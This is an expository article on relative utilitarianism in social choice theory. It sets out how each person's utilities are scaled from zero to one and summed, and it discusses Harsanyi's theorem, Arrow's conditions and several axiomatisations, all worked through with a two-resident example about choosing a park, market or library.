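# Relative utilitarianism: adding up preferences after scaling each person's from zero to one

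## Utility from lotteries and the zero-to-one scale

Relative utilitarianism is a rule for ranking options for a group of people. It scores each option from 0 to 1 for each person, with 0 for the option the person likes least and 1 for the one they like best, and then ranks the options by the sum of their scores. The rule belongs to social choice theory, the part of economics and philosophy that studies how to turn many people's preferences into one ranking. Like older forms of utilitarianism, it adds up utilities, but its scores come entirely from what people prefer, including what they prefer when the outcome is uncertain, so it needs no measure of happiness.

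Suppose a town can put a park, a market or a library on a vacant site, and only two residents, Ann and Bo, care which. Ann prefers the park to the market and the market to the library. Bo's order is the reverse. A vote between any two of the options ends in a tie, so voting can't settle the choice. It would help to know how the market compares with each resident's best and worst options. Ann, for example, might think it nearly as good as the park or nearly as bad as the library, and her choices between lotteries would show which.

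### Choices between lotteries

A lottery here is a list of options with a probability for each, such as a 60% chance of the park and a 40% chance of the library. In their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries are consistent in certain ways, we can assign each option a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. A lottery's expected value is the average of its options' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The numbers assigned to the options are the person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

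Bonanno (2015), in an open-access textbook on game theory, sets out four consistency conditions. First, the person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Second, between two lotteries that can end only in the person's best or worst option, the person prefers the one with the higher chance of the best. Third, for every option there is some probability at which the person is indifferent between having that option for certain and a lottery between the best and the worst. Fourth, replacing an option in a lottery with something the person finds equally good makes the lottery neither better nor worse for that person.

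The proof assigns each option a utility u, chosen so that the person is indifferent between the option and a lottery that gives the best option with probability u and the worst option otherwise. In any lottery over several options, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, each option can be replaced in turn with its matching best-or-worst lottery. By the last condition, the person is indifferent to every replacement. At the end only the best and worst options remain, and the overall chance of the best is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …, which is the expected value of u. Since the person prefers a higher chance of the best, ranking lotteries by the expected value of u reproduces their preferences.

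This also gives a way to measure utility. Bonanno notes that with m options, an interviewer needs at most m − 1 questions, one to get the ranking and one for each option between the top and the bottom. Ann has only one such option, the market. The interviewer asks her what chance of getting the park, and otherwise the library, would be just as good as getting the market for certain, and she answers 70%.

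Real people do not always meet the conditions. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked people well trained in probability to rank two pairs of gambles. Most preferred an 89% chance of $5 million to a 90% chance of $1 million. Most also preferred $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $5 million, a 10% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utilities fit both answers. If getting nothing has utility 0, $5 million has utility 1 and $1 million has utility u, the first answer requires 0.89 > 0.9u, so u must be below 89/90. The second requires u > 0.89 + 0.1u, so u must be above 89/90. Bonanno takes the paradox as a reason to treat expected utility as a theory of how rational people should choose, not as a description of how people actually choose. Relative utilitarianism has the same limitation, because someone who answers as most of Allais's subjects did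 has no utilities to scale unless they revise one of the answers.

### Why raw utilities of two people do not add

Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change how expected utility ranks lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only in these two ways. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, much as they are for temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both.

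Suppose the interviewer has recorded Ann's utilities as park 30, market 24 and library 10, and Bo's as park 5, market 6 and library 7. The sums are 35 for the park, 30 for the market and 17 for the library, so the park wins. But the numbers 50, 60 and 70 represent Bo's preferences just as well. With those, the sums are 80, 84 and 80, and the market wins. With 100, 120 and 140, they are 130, 144 and 150, and the library wins. Multiplying Bo's original numbers by any positive number k leaves his preferences unchanged, but the park comes first when k is below 6, the market when k is between 6 and 14, and the library when k is above 14.

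Only the unit causes this, since adding 1,000 to all of Bo's utilities raises every total by 1,000 and leaves the order unchanged. The game theorists Luce and Raiffa made this point in 1957, writing that the zero point is of no real concern in applications but "the arbitrary unit of measurement gives trouble" (quoted in Gonczarowski and Segev, *Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2026). Gonczarowski and Segev add that the mainstream view in social choice theory rules out comparing utilities between people at all.

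### The scaling formula

Relative utilitarianism fixes the zero point and the unit in the same way for everybody. If u is any utility function for a person, the scaled utility of an option x is

s(x) = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

The denominator is the person's range. Ann's range is 30 − 10 = 20, so the market scores (24 − 10)/20 = 0.7 for her. Bo's range is 7 − 5 = 2, so the market scores (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5 for him. "Best" and "worst" refer to a stated set of options, called the reference set. Here the reference set is the three buildings, and a different set could produce a different winner.

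| | Park | Market | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, raw utility | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| Bo, raw utility | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Raw sum | 35 | 30 | 17 |
| Ann, scaled | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bo, scaled | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scaled sum | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |

The market wins with 1.2, and the park and the library tie at 1. This result doesn't depend on which raw numbers the interviewer started from. Adding a constant to all of a person's utilities leaves both differences in the formula unchanged, and a common factor cancels between the top and the bottom. But dividing by the range still sets an exchange rate, with one point on Bo's raw scale counting as much as ten points on Ann's. This corresponds to k = 10 in the calculation above, well inside the band where the market comes first.

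Ann's score of 0.7 for the market means that she is indifferent between the market for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the park and a 30% chance of the library. On her raw scale, the lottery's expected utility is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24, the same as the market's. Bo is indifferent between the market and an even chance of the library, his best option, or the park, his worst. The scores show where the market falls between each person's extremes but not how far apart those extremes are, so two people whose ranges both equal 1 may have very unequal stakes.

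The formula is undefined for someone who is indifferent among all the options, because the range is then zero and the formula would divide by it. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give such a person a score of 0 for every option, so the person has no effect on the ranking.

Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of these scaled utilities over all the people concerned, and ranks lotteries by the expected value of that sum. For example, a coin toss between the park and the library gives Ann 0.5 and Bo 0.5, for a total of 1. The rule is also anonymous, so every total would stay the same if Ann and Bo exchanged preferences.

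### Harsanyi's theorem

The rule scales utilities and then adds them, and the adding has firmer support than the scaling. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) conceded that the old view of social welfare, as a sum of utilities measured and compared by intuition, had not survived the Pareto school's criticism. He then derived a sum from premises about preferences instead.

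One premise is that everybody's preferences between lotteries satisfy the expected-utility conditions, and that society's ranking of lotteries does so as well. The other is a Pareto condition: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society, and if someone gains and no one loses, society approves. Harsanyi's theorem is that, whatever utility functions one picks to represent the individuals, society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of them,

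W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where one can choose every weight to be positive.

If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be indifferent too. The social value of a lottery can therefore depend only on the individual expected utilities. The next step of the proof uses a fair coin to decide between two lotteries. Each person's expected utility is then the average of their expected utilities from the two lotteries. Because society also follows expected utility, the social value is the average of the two social values. With a biased coin, both averages are weighted by the coin's probabilities. For this to hold in every case, the social value must be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant.

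Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, give a further condition that makes the weights unique once one has chosen the utility functions. For each person, there must be two lotteries that everyone else finds equally good but that person does not. Ann and Bo meet this condition. Bo is indifferent between the market and a coin toss between the park and the library, while Ann prefers the market. Ann is indifferent between the market and a lottery with a 70% chance of the park and a 30% chance of the library, while Bo, who scores that lottery at only 0.3, prefers the market.

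The theorem does not fix the size of the weights. With scaled utilities and a total weight of 1 split between the two residents, the park wins if Ann's share is above 5/8, the market wins if it is between 5/12 and 5/8, and the library wins if it is below 5/12. All three outcomes are compatible with Harsanyi's premises. The premises do require the market to rank above the coin toss between the park and the library, because Ann prefers the market and Bo is indifferent. A weight also means little by itself, since doubling all of Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves society's ranking unchanged.

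The premises also allow the weights to change when people's preferences change. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give two examples. A planner could give almost no weight to people whose preferences show "bad taste", which would be a kind of paternalism, or extra weight to people whose preferences are unusual, to protect a minority. Relative utilitarianism excludes both because it gives everybody's scaled utility the same weight, whatever their preferences.

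There is a dispute about whether the theorem concerns utilitarianism at all. According to Karni and Weymark, the economist Amartya Sen raised the objection in 1976 and Weymark later formalised it. The expected-utility conditions apply to a ranking of lotteries. If a score between 0 and 1 represents somebody's ranking, its square represents the ranking equally well, since squaring preserves the order. If the squared score is the true measure of that person's welfare, Harsanyi's weighted sum of unsquared scores is not a sum of welfare. Karni and Weymark accept that mathematics cannot show that scaled utility measures welfare. They treat it as a value judgement that differences in scaled utility are the right measure of gains and losses, both within one life and between people. Anyone who calls the rule utilitarian in the traditional sense needs some such judgement, but one can still use the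 rule to rank options without it.

### Arrow's conditions

Kenneth Arrow had approached the same problem a few years before Harsanyi, using only people's rankings. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), started from a familiar paradox of voting. One voter ranks three options A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; a third ranks them C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so majority voting does not yield a ranking. Arrow asked whether some other method would do better, and required five things of it:

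- The method produces a complete and transitive social ranking for every combination of individual rankings that could reasonably occur.
- If an option moves up in some people's rankings, falls in nobody's, and nothing else changes, it still beats whatever it beat before.
- Society's choice from a menu, the set of options open to it at the time, depends only on how people rank the options on that menu. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
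- For any two options, some combination of individual rankings leads society to prefer the first, and some combination leads it to prefer the second.
- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences automatically become society's.

He proved that no method satisfies all five when there are at least three options. In 1963 he restated the theorem with a Pareto condition in place of the second and fourth requirements.

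The independence condition matters most for relative utilitarianism. Arrow illustrated it with an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have handed in their lists. He argued that we should strike out the dead candidate's name and go by the order of the rest. The points system that many clubs use can violate this condition. Suppose three voters rank four candidates, with 4 points for a first place and 1 for a last. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If we remove y, whom every voter places below x, and count again with 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie at 7.

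Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow's framework contains another, implicit requirement. He assumed a single social ranking of all conceivable options, from which society picks the highest one available, so making an option unavailable cannot change how society ranks the others. This requirement is different from ignoring people's preferences about unavailable options, and the club election involves both.

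Utilities from lotteries hold more information than a ranking of the options, but they do not avoid Arrow's impossibility so long as the other conditions stand. Börgers and Choo cite a proof by Sen that the impossibility remains when everyone has expected-utility preferences, and they conclude that relative utilitarianism must violate the independence condition. For example, the gap between Ann's scores for the park and the market depends on how bad she finds the library, even when nobody can build a library.

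### Early history of the rule

In his 1951 book, Arrow rejected the idea of scaling utilities from 0 to 1 and adding them, calling it "extremely unsatisfactory", as Gonczarowski and Segev report. He objected that dominated options could alter the result. (An option is dominated if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.) Even a proposal that no sensible committee would adopt could stretch someone's scale and so change the ranking of the serious proposals.

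The name came much later, when Dhillon and Mertens used it as the title of a discussion paper, *Relative Utilitarianism* (1993), and of the article that followed in *Econometrica* (1999). In the article, they showed that the rule is the only one to satisfy a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main change is to independence, which is weakened so that the social ranking may respond to how intense people's preferences are. Their abstract opens with a quoted passage that explains why this change was needed. If comparisons between people have to rest on preferences alone, then the evidence that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x can only come from how both of them rank x and y against other options.

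Economists have since derived the rule from several sets of premises. Karni and Weymark, for instance, stay close to Harsanyi and consider a single preference profile (one list of everybody's preferences). They add a requirement of impartiality between two people in conflict, which is enough to make the weights equal.

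## The argument from treating two equal claims equally

Harsanyi's premises make society's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities but don't fix the weights, so in the town's case any of the three buildings could win. Karni and Weymark fix the weights by adding the premise that society should be indifferent when two people want opposite things equally strongly and nobody else cares. To apply this premise, we need a way to tell when two people want things equally strongly.

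### Strength of preference as a difference in probability

As before, if a person finds a lottery just as good as getting their best option with probability p and their worst otherwise, their scaled utility for the lottery is p. Karni and Weymark define a person's strength of preference for one lottery over another as the difference between their scaled utilities for the two. Ann's strength of preference is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for the park over the market and 0.7 for the market over the library. Bo's is 0.5 for the library over the market and 0.5 for the market over the park.

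We can also read these figures like willingness to pay, but measured in probability instead of money. If Ann were certain to get the park, she would accept up to a 30 percent chance of getting the library instead, rather than switch to the market.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already suggested something similar. They thought it plausible that the probability that matches a middle option shows how strongly a person prefers the best option to the middle one, compared with how strongly the same person prefers the middle one to the worst. Karni and Weymark go further by assuming that a difference in scaled utility measures how much a person gains or loses, and that equal differences are equal gains even when they belong to different people. They present both as ethical assumptions.

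### Conflicts between two people

Karni and Weymark call a situation two-person if one person prefers lottery p to lottery q, another prefers q to p, and everybody else is indifferent. Their impartiality axiom applies only to these situations, and it requires society to be indifferent between p and q if the two opposing preferences are equally strong.

They restrict the axiom in this way because people can judge a conflict between two parties more confidently than one among many competing interests. Other social choice theorists also start by settling how to rank options when at most two people care, then work out the rest of the ranking from conditions that most people accept.

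If only Ann and Bo care, their disagreement over the park and the library is a two-person situation. Ann gains 1 from having the park instead of the library and Bo loses 1, so the axiom requires society to be indifferent. In Harsanyi's weighted sum, the park's value is Ann's weight and the library's value is Bo's weight, so the two weights must be equal. Ann's share of the total weight is then 1/2, which lies between 5/12 and 5/8, the range in which the market has the highest weighted sum. A planner who gave Ann a share of 2/3 would choose the park, and so would side with Ann against Bo's equally strong claim to the library.

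### From indifference to equal weights

In a larger group, somebody else will usually care about the options on which Ann and Bo disagree. The proof therefore needs two lotteries that Ann and Bo rank in opposite ways and that leave everybody else indifferent. Such lotteries exist under independent prospects, the condition that makes Harsanyi's weights unique. This condition says that for each person there is a pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

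We can reuse the pairs given earlier for Ann and Bo. Ann scores the market 0.7 and the coin toss between the park and the library 0.5, while Bo is indifferent. Bo scores the market 0.5 and the lottery with a 70% chance of the park 0.3, while Ann is indifferent. Both gaps happen to be 0.2. If Ann's gap had been 0.4, we could have halved it by replacing her better lottery with an even mixture of her better and worse ones.

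Next we combine the pairs with a fair coin. Lottery X gives an even chance of Ann's better lottery or Bo's worse one. Lottery Y gives an even chance of Ann's worse lottery or Bo's better one.

| | Park | Market | Library | Ann's score | Bo's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | 35% | 50% | 15% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Lottery Y | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Ann prefers X by 0.1 and Bo prefers Y by 0.1. In a larger group, everyone else would be indifferent within each of the original pairs, and so would be indifferent between X and Y too. The impartiality axiom then requires society to be indifferent, and in Harsanyi's weighted sum this means that

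0.7 × w(Ann) + 0.4 × w(Bo) = 0.6 × w(Ann) + 0.5 × w(Bo)

which simplifies to 0.1 × w(Ann) = 0.1 × w(Bo). The same construction works for any two people in the group, so everybody's weight is the same. Dividing by that common weight leaves the plain sum of scaled utilities. The converse is easy to check, because when one person's gain equals another's loss, a plain sum does not change.

The usual way to obtain equal weights is to assume anonymity, which requires society's ranking to stay the same when people swap preferences and so needs more than one preference profile. Mongin and d'Aspremont wrote in 1998 that it seemed impossible to do without anonymity or a similar condition linking different profiles. Karni and Weymark reply that this claim is too strong, because information about strength of preference can yield equal weights within a single profile. Their axiom also rules out the planner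 who gives less weight to people with "bad taste", because applying it to each profile in turn makes the weights equal whatever anybody prefers.

### Groups to which the axiom does not apply

The independent prospects condition requires more options than people. Ann, Bo and the three buildings just meet this requirement, but a third resident with preferences of their own would violate it. Ann's and Bo's scores for a lottery together determine its three probabilities, so at least one of them has a preference between any two different lotteries, and no pair of lotteries can matter only to the third resident. A town in which 10,000 residents cared about the choice would need more than 10,000 options. That may be less of an obstacle when the options are complicated policies. Börgers and Choo, who also need many options, remark that the United States could probably choose among far more income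 tax codes than it has citizens.

The condition also fails whenever two people have the same preferences, however many options there are. Suppose Bo has a neighbour who agrees with him about everything. Whenever Ann and Bo disagree, the neighbour sides with Bo, so a two-person situation never arises and the impartiality axiom never applies. Relative utilitarianism gives the library 2, the market 1.7 and the park 1. But a planner who counted Ann ten times as heavily as each of the others would choose the park, and would also satisfy all the other premises.

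Karni and Weymark rightly call independent prospects a mild assumption compared with the usual one in theorems about a single profile, which is that every possible pattern of preferences over three options occurs somewhere among the available options. But many groups contain people who have the same preferences, and for those groups the case for equal weights has to rest on something else, such as anonymity.

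### Equal levels instead of equal differences

Karni (1998), in *Impartiality*, had reached the same weights without measuring strength of preference. He worked in the setting of Harsanyi's earlier argument, from 1953, in which an observer ranks social arrangements as if equally likely to be any member of society. As Karni and Weymark restate it, the observer compares allocations, which give each person their own lottery. Ann might get the market while Bo gets the park, as though each lived in a separate copy of the town.

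Karni assumes that a given chance of one's best option, with the worst option otherwise, makes everybody equally well off. Ann with the market is then as well off as Bo with a 70% chance of the library and a 30% chance of the park. Now compare two allocations:

| | What Ann gets | Ann's level | What Bo gets | Bo's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation 1 | Market | 0.7 | Park | 0 |
| Allocation 2 | Library | 0 | 70% library, 30% park | 0.7 |

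Ann and Bo have changed places between the two allocations, so Karni's impartiality condition requires the observer to be indifferent between them. On the interviewer's raw scales, moving from allocation 2 to allocation 1 raises Ann's utility by 24 − 10 = 14 and lowers Bo's by 6.4 − 5 = 1.4. An observer who adds up weighted raw utilities can be indifferent only if Bo's weight is ten times Ann's. Bo's range is 2 and Ann's is 20, so weights of 1/2 for Bo and 1/20 for Ann have the right ratio. Karni never scales the utilities, but weighting each person's utility by the inverse of their range ranks the options exactly as relative utilitarianism does.

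The two allocations contain the same two levels, 0.7 and 0, so it makes no difference how much better 0.7 is than 0. Even someone who cared only about the worst-off resident could accept Karni's condition. They could not accept the newer axiom, which requires indifference between lotteries X and Y. Bo has the lower score in both, with 0.4 under X and 0.5 under Y, so they would prefer Y. Raschka identifies the same point of disagreement in an unpublished 2023 paper, which Karni and Weymark discuss. When two people's interests conflict, society may have a reason to favor one of them because that person has more to gain or is worse off. Equal gains and losses are enough for indifference only if we refuse to compare how well off people are.

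Karni's approach also has drawbacks. He has to assume that Ann with the library is exactly as badly off as Bo with the park, while the newer axiom requires only that the distance from worst to best count equally for both. The observer must also rank allocations that give the two residents different outcomes, which no town could carry out because whatever stands on the site is there for both. Karni and Weymark avoid this problem because in their version everybody faces the same lottery.

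### Equally bad dictatorships

In *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, Segal (2000) considers a society that has to choose a policy for dividing its resources among its members. His key axiom is that people agree that always giving everything to one person is as bad as always giving everything to any other person. With his other axioms, this implies that the best policy maximises a weighted sum of utilities, where each person's weight is the inverse of the highest utility they could get from society's resources. Segal points out that the policy doesn't depend on which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are used to represent people's preferences. This holds only if the utility of receiving nothing is 0 for everyone, so each person's highest utility is the difference between their utility from receiving everything and their utility from receiving nothing.

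Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, gives a variant of the argument in which a neutral arbitrator ranks rules for settling disputes. If a dispute ends without agreement, every party keeps what they already have, and that outcome sets the zero point. The arbitrator's ranking has to meet three conditions:

- If one rule is at least as good as another for every party in every dispute, the arbitrator ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for someone in some dispute, the arbitrator ranks it higher.
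- Mixing each of two rules with the same third rule, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the arbitrator prefers. The proportions may vary from dispute to dispute.
- The arbitrator is indifferent between all dictatorships, where a dictatorship is a rule that always gives one party the whole gain and leaves the others with what they had.

The arbitrator need not be able to compare every pair of rules. Pivato proves that relative utilitarianism never ranks below another rule in any ranking that meets the conditions, and that it is the only rule for which this is true. If the arbitrator can compare every pair, relative utilitarianism ranks at least as high as any other rule.

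We can apply the same reasoning to the vacant site, with each resident's worst option as the zero point. Building the park gives Ann her way and Bo his worst option, while building the library does the reverse. If these outcomes are equally bad, a coin toss between them is just as bad. The market is better than the coin toss, because Ann prefers it and Bo is indifferent. We can therefore rank the market above both the park and the library without assigning any weights.

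The lotteries X and Y fit the same pattern. Both give a 50% chance of the market and split the other 50% between the park and the library. Someone who follows the mixing condition and finds the park and the library equally bad must also be indifferent between X and Y. So for Ann and Bo, indifference between dictatorships has the same effect as the impartiality axiom.

In a larger group, one of the two premises can hold without the other. When one person receives all of society's resources, everyone else is left with nothing, so each dictatorship is good for exactly one person. But when one person chooses a building, the choice may suit others too. If Bo's like-minded neighbour also counts, letting Bo decide gives two people their best option, while letting Ann decide gives only Ann hers. If we called these dictatorships equally bad, Ann would get as much weight as Bo and his neighbour together.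 Segal's axiom therefore supports equal weights for scaled utilities only where nobody benefits from someone else having everything.

Segal attributes the axiom to the members of society themselves and describes it as a minimal degree of consideration for other people. Pivato thinks it is too demanding to expect this of them lightly, since even great champions of democracy often seem to feel that their own dictatorship would be less evil than someone else's. He therefore gives the judgement to an arbitrator. That makes the axiom easier to believe, but the members of society no longer arrive at the policy through their own moral judgements, as they do in Segal's version.

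### How much the measure of strength decides

The impartiality axiom requires society to treat equal claims equally, but we need a separate way to decide which claims are equal. If we had measured strength of preference on the interviewer's raw scales, society would have to be indifferent whenever Ann's raw gain equalled Bo's raw loss. The raw utilities would then get equal weights, and the park would win with 35.

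The raw scales are arbitrary, but other units are not. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed the just-noticeable difference, the smallest improvement a person can detect. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) use this unit to derive a weighted utilitarian rule in which the weights depend on each person's just-noticeable differences. They argue that data on consumers' choices are enough to find these differences. Suppose that Ann can distinguish ten evenly spaced steps between the library and the park, and Bo only five. If every step counts equally, the park wins with 10, against 7 + 2.5 = 9.5 for the market and 5 for the library, and we have still treated equal claims equally.

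People who agree to measure preferences against a range can still disagree about which range to use. Gonczarowski and Segev start from different axioms and derive a range for each person that covers only undominated options and lotteries.

Karni (2003), in *Impartiality and interpersonal comparisons of variations in well-being*, defines impartiality as "equal treatment of equal claims". According to Karni and Weymark, the 2003 paper takes as given a judgement about which claims are equal, without specifying where that judgement comes from. Differences in scaled utility are one possible basis for it. Few people would object to treating equal claims equally, so disputes about the weights are mostly about the basis for judging claims equal.

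Sen and Weymark's objection that expected-utility theory does not fix a scale of welfare applies here. Squared scores rank lotteries in the same order and still run from 0 to 1, but on the squared scale Ann's claim to X over Y is 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13, and Bo's claim to Y over X is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The claims are no longer equal, so the axiom no longer requires indifference between X and Y. The two scales can correspond to real differences between people. Ann's score of 0.7 for the market may mean that she likes it almost as much as the park, or that she likes it only moderately and dislikes taking risks. Her choices between lotteries would be the same in both cases.

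Karni and Weymark offer three defences of their measure. The first is von Neumann and Morgenstern's idea that a difference in probability is a natural measure of how strong a preference is. The second is simplicity, because once we know the utilities of the options we can calculate the utility of any lottery. The third is that, of all the scales that run from 0 to 1 and rank lotteries as the person does, only the ordinary one keeps equal claims equal in every mixture of the two options. Ann and Bo, for example, have equal and opposite claims on the park and the library. If the chance of the park rises from 50% to 80%, with the library otherwise, Ann gains 0.3 on the ordinary scale and Bo loses 0.3, so their claims are still equal. On the squared scale, Ann gains 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39 and Bo loses 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21.

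They admit all three arguments are "contentious". Simplicity makes the calculation easier, but it isn't a moral reason. The appeal to naturalness doesn't help us tell a strong preference from a dislike of risk. The argument from mixtures is better, but it will only persuade people who think a shift of 30 percentage points matters equally wherever it begins. Bo's chance of his best option falls from 50% to 20%, while Ann's rises from 50% to 80%. Someone who gives priority to people with poor prospects would say Bo has the stronger claim.

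Karni and Weymark add that no other measure seems able to support their derivation, and the squared scale illustrates the difficulty. On that scale, Ann and Bo have equal claims on the park and the library, so their weights must be equal. They also have equal claims on the market and a lottery with roughly an 85% chance of the park and a 15% chance of the library, since moving from the market to the lottery raises Ann's score by about 0.23 and lowers Bo's by about the same amount. But on the ordinary scale, which Harsanyi's sum uses, that move raises Ann's score by about 0.15 and lowers Bo's by about 0.35. Society can then be indifferent between the market and the lottery only if Ann's weight is more than twice Bo's, so no pair of weights meets both requirements. Harsanyi's premises therefore exclude the squared scale for anyone who accepts that society should follow expected utility. They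 do not exclude a different unit for each person, such as the just-noticeable difference.

Karni and Weymark reply to Sen and Weymark that their own measure is a normative judgement. In this they follow the economist Philippe Mongin, who argued in 1994 that only a normative claim could establish that expected-utility theory identifies the strengths of preference that matter for social evaluation. Karni and Weymark concede that an objective measure of each person's well-being, if there were one, would not plausibly match scaled utility for everybody, so their rule would not add up well-being in that sense. But they doubt that adding up the objective measure would be more appealing, because the result would depend on people's different capacities for well-being. They also say they have not claimed to give a compelling argument for using relative utilitarianism to make collective decisions.

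Börgers and Choo avoid the normative judgement by reasoning in the opposite direction. They infer from a planner's indifference between X and Y that the planner trades Ann's scaled utility for Bo's one to one. But with only one preference profile, any other positive rate would also be consistent with Harsanyi's premises, so they need conditions on how the planner's choices change between profiles.

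## The argument from weakening Arrow's conditions

A planner can satisfy Harsanyi's premises for each preference profile and still treat people inconsistently from one profile to the next. Ann might count as much as Bo today and half as much tomorrow, because she has come to like the market less. Excluding this requires conditions that compare profiles. Arrow's framework allows such conditions, since he asked for a method that turns every profile into a social ranking. Dhillon and Mertens, and several economists after them, derive relative utilitarianism in that framework. They all have to weaken one of Arrow's conditions, because assuming expected utility is not enough to avoid his impossibility result.

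### Expected utility and the impossibility

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds under expected utility. Börgers and Choo add that Kalai and Schmeidler (1977) and Hylland (1980) proved stronger versions.

The independence condition excludes the extra information that lotteries provide. Peitler and Schlag note that this condition, combined with Arrow's assumption of a single ranking for all menus, makes society's ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. We can't learn how strongly someone prefers a park to a library from lotteries between just those two, since anyone who prefers the park prefers whichever lottery gives it the higher chance. To learn more, we would need to bring in a third option, which the condition doesn't allow.

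We can see the clash in a small case. Suppose that Ann and Bo rank the three buildings in opposite orders, so they disagree about every pair. Under anonymity it doesn't matter which of them takes which side, and under the independence condition nothing else about their preferences matters either. Society must therefore rank the buildings the same way in every such case, whichever building they both put in the middle. Some building, say the library, comes last in that ranking or ties for last.

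Now suppose Ann ranks the park first, the library second and the market last, Bo ranks them in reverse, and both score the library at 0.9. A coin toss between the park and the market gives each of them an expected score of only 0.5, so by the Pareto condition society prefers the library to the coin toss. But society ranks the library no higher than either the park or the market, so under expected utility it can't prefer the library to a coin toss between them. If the park or the market had come last in society's ranking instead, putting that option in the middle of Ann's and Bo's orders would lead to the same contradiction.

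Relative utilitarianism avoids the contradiction by violating the independence condition. If Ann's score for the market fell from 0.7 to 0.4, the market's total would fall from 1.2 to 0.9, below the park's 1, even though Ann would still prefer the park to the market and Bo would still prefer the market to the park. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) contains a similar example.

### Dhillon and Mertens's seven axioms

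Dhillon and Mertens made a first attempt at an axiomatisation in 1993. Dhillon and Mertens (1996), in *Relative utilitarianism an improved axiomatisation*, largely replaced those axioms with a new set, and the *Econometrica* article, which has seven axioms, followed in 1999. A web page, *Trying to understand Dhillon & Mertens's characterization of (normalized) range voting* (2010), lists all seven, though its author admits to guessing at two. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, restate the more technical ones with greater care.

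Here, p ≿ᵢ q means that person i finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, p ≻ᵢ q means that i prefers p to q, and p ∼ᵢ q means that i is indifferent between them. The same symbols without a subscript describe society's ranking, and a prime marks a second profile. A is the set of all options, whether or not they are on the menu.

- **Individualism.** If everybody is indifferent among all lotteries, so is society. If p ∼ᵢ q for all i, p and q, then p ∼ q for all p and q.
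- **Non-triviality.** Society is not always indifferent. In some profile there are lotteries with p ≻ q.
- **No ill will.** When everyone except person i is totally indifferent, ≿ is not always the reverse of ≿ᵢ.
- **Anonymity.** If people swap preferences, ≿′ is the same as ≿.
- **Monotonicity.** Suppose that person i is totally indifferent and that r ∼ p ≿ q. Person i then forms preferences with p ∼ᵢ′ q ≻ᵢ′ r, and nobody else changes. If q ∼′ r, then p ≿′ q.
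- **Independence of redundant alternatives.** Let A′ be part of A, and suppose that in both profiles every option outside A′ is redundant, meaning that everyone finds it equal to one and the same lottery over A′. If ≿ᵢ and ≿ᵢ′ agree on lotteries over A′ for every i, then ≿ and ≿′ agree on them too.
- **Continuity.** Let one person's utility for one option approach a limit while everything else stays fixed. If society's rankings approach a limit ≿\*, then in the limiting profile society either has the ranking ≿\* or is totally indifferent.

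The monotonicity axiom looks odd because Dhillon and Mertens made it as weak as they could. d'Aspremont and Gevers give a simpler and stronger version without r, which says that if p ≿ q when person i is totally indifferent, and i's new preferences make p and q equally good for i, then p ≿′ q. Someone who is indifferent between p and q should not reverse society's ranking of them by forming preferences about other options.

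The axiom about redundant alternatives replaces Arrow's independence condition and is much weaker. The market is not redundant for Ann and Bo, because Ann finds it equal to a 70% chance of the park and Bo to a 50% chance. The axiom therefore lets society use everything in their preferences over the three buildings. If somebody proposes a café that both residents score 0.5, the café is redundant, because both find it equal to a coin toss between the park and the library. If Ann's score for it then rises to 0.6 and Bo's falls to 0.4, it is still redundant, because both now find it equal to a 60% chance of the park. The axiom then requires society to keep the same ranking of the park, the market and the library.

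A redundant option adds no combination of expected utilities that lotteries over the other options don't already provide. In the working paper *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon (1995) makes this exact. If society is indifferent whenever everyone is, the axiom holds if and only if Harsanyi's weights depend only on the set of utility combinations that lotteries can produce. Anyone who thinks that only utilities matter should find the axiom easy to accept. Its weak point is that someone who thinks it matters what an option is, for instance because it violates a right, has no reason to ignore everything except the utilities.

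### From the axioms to equal weights

Peitler and Schlag call Dhillon and Mertens's proof intricate. In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) proves a very similar theorem from stronger versions of monotonicity and continuity, and his proof makes it easier to see what each axiom contributes.

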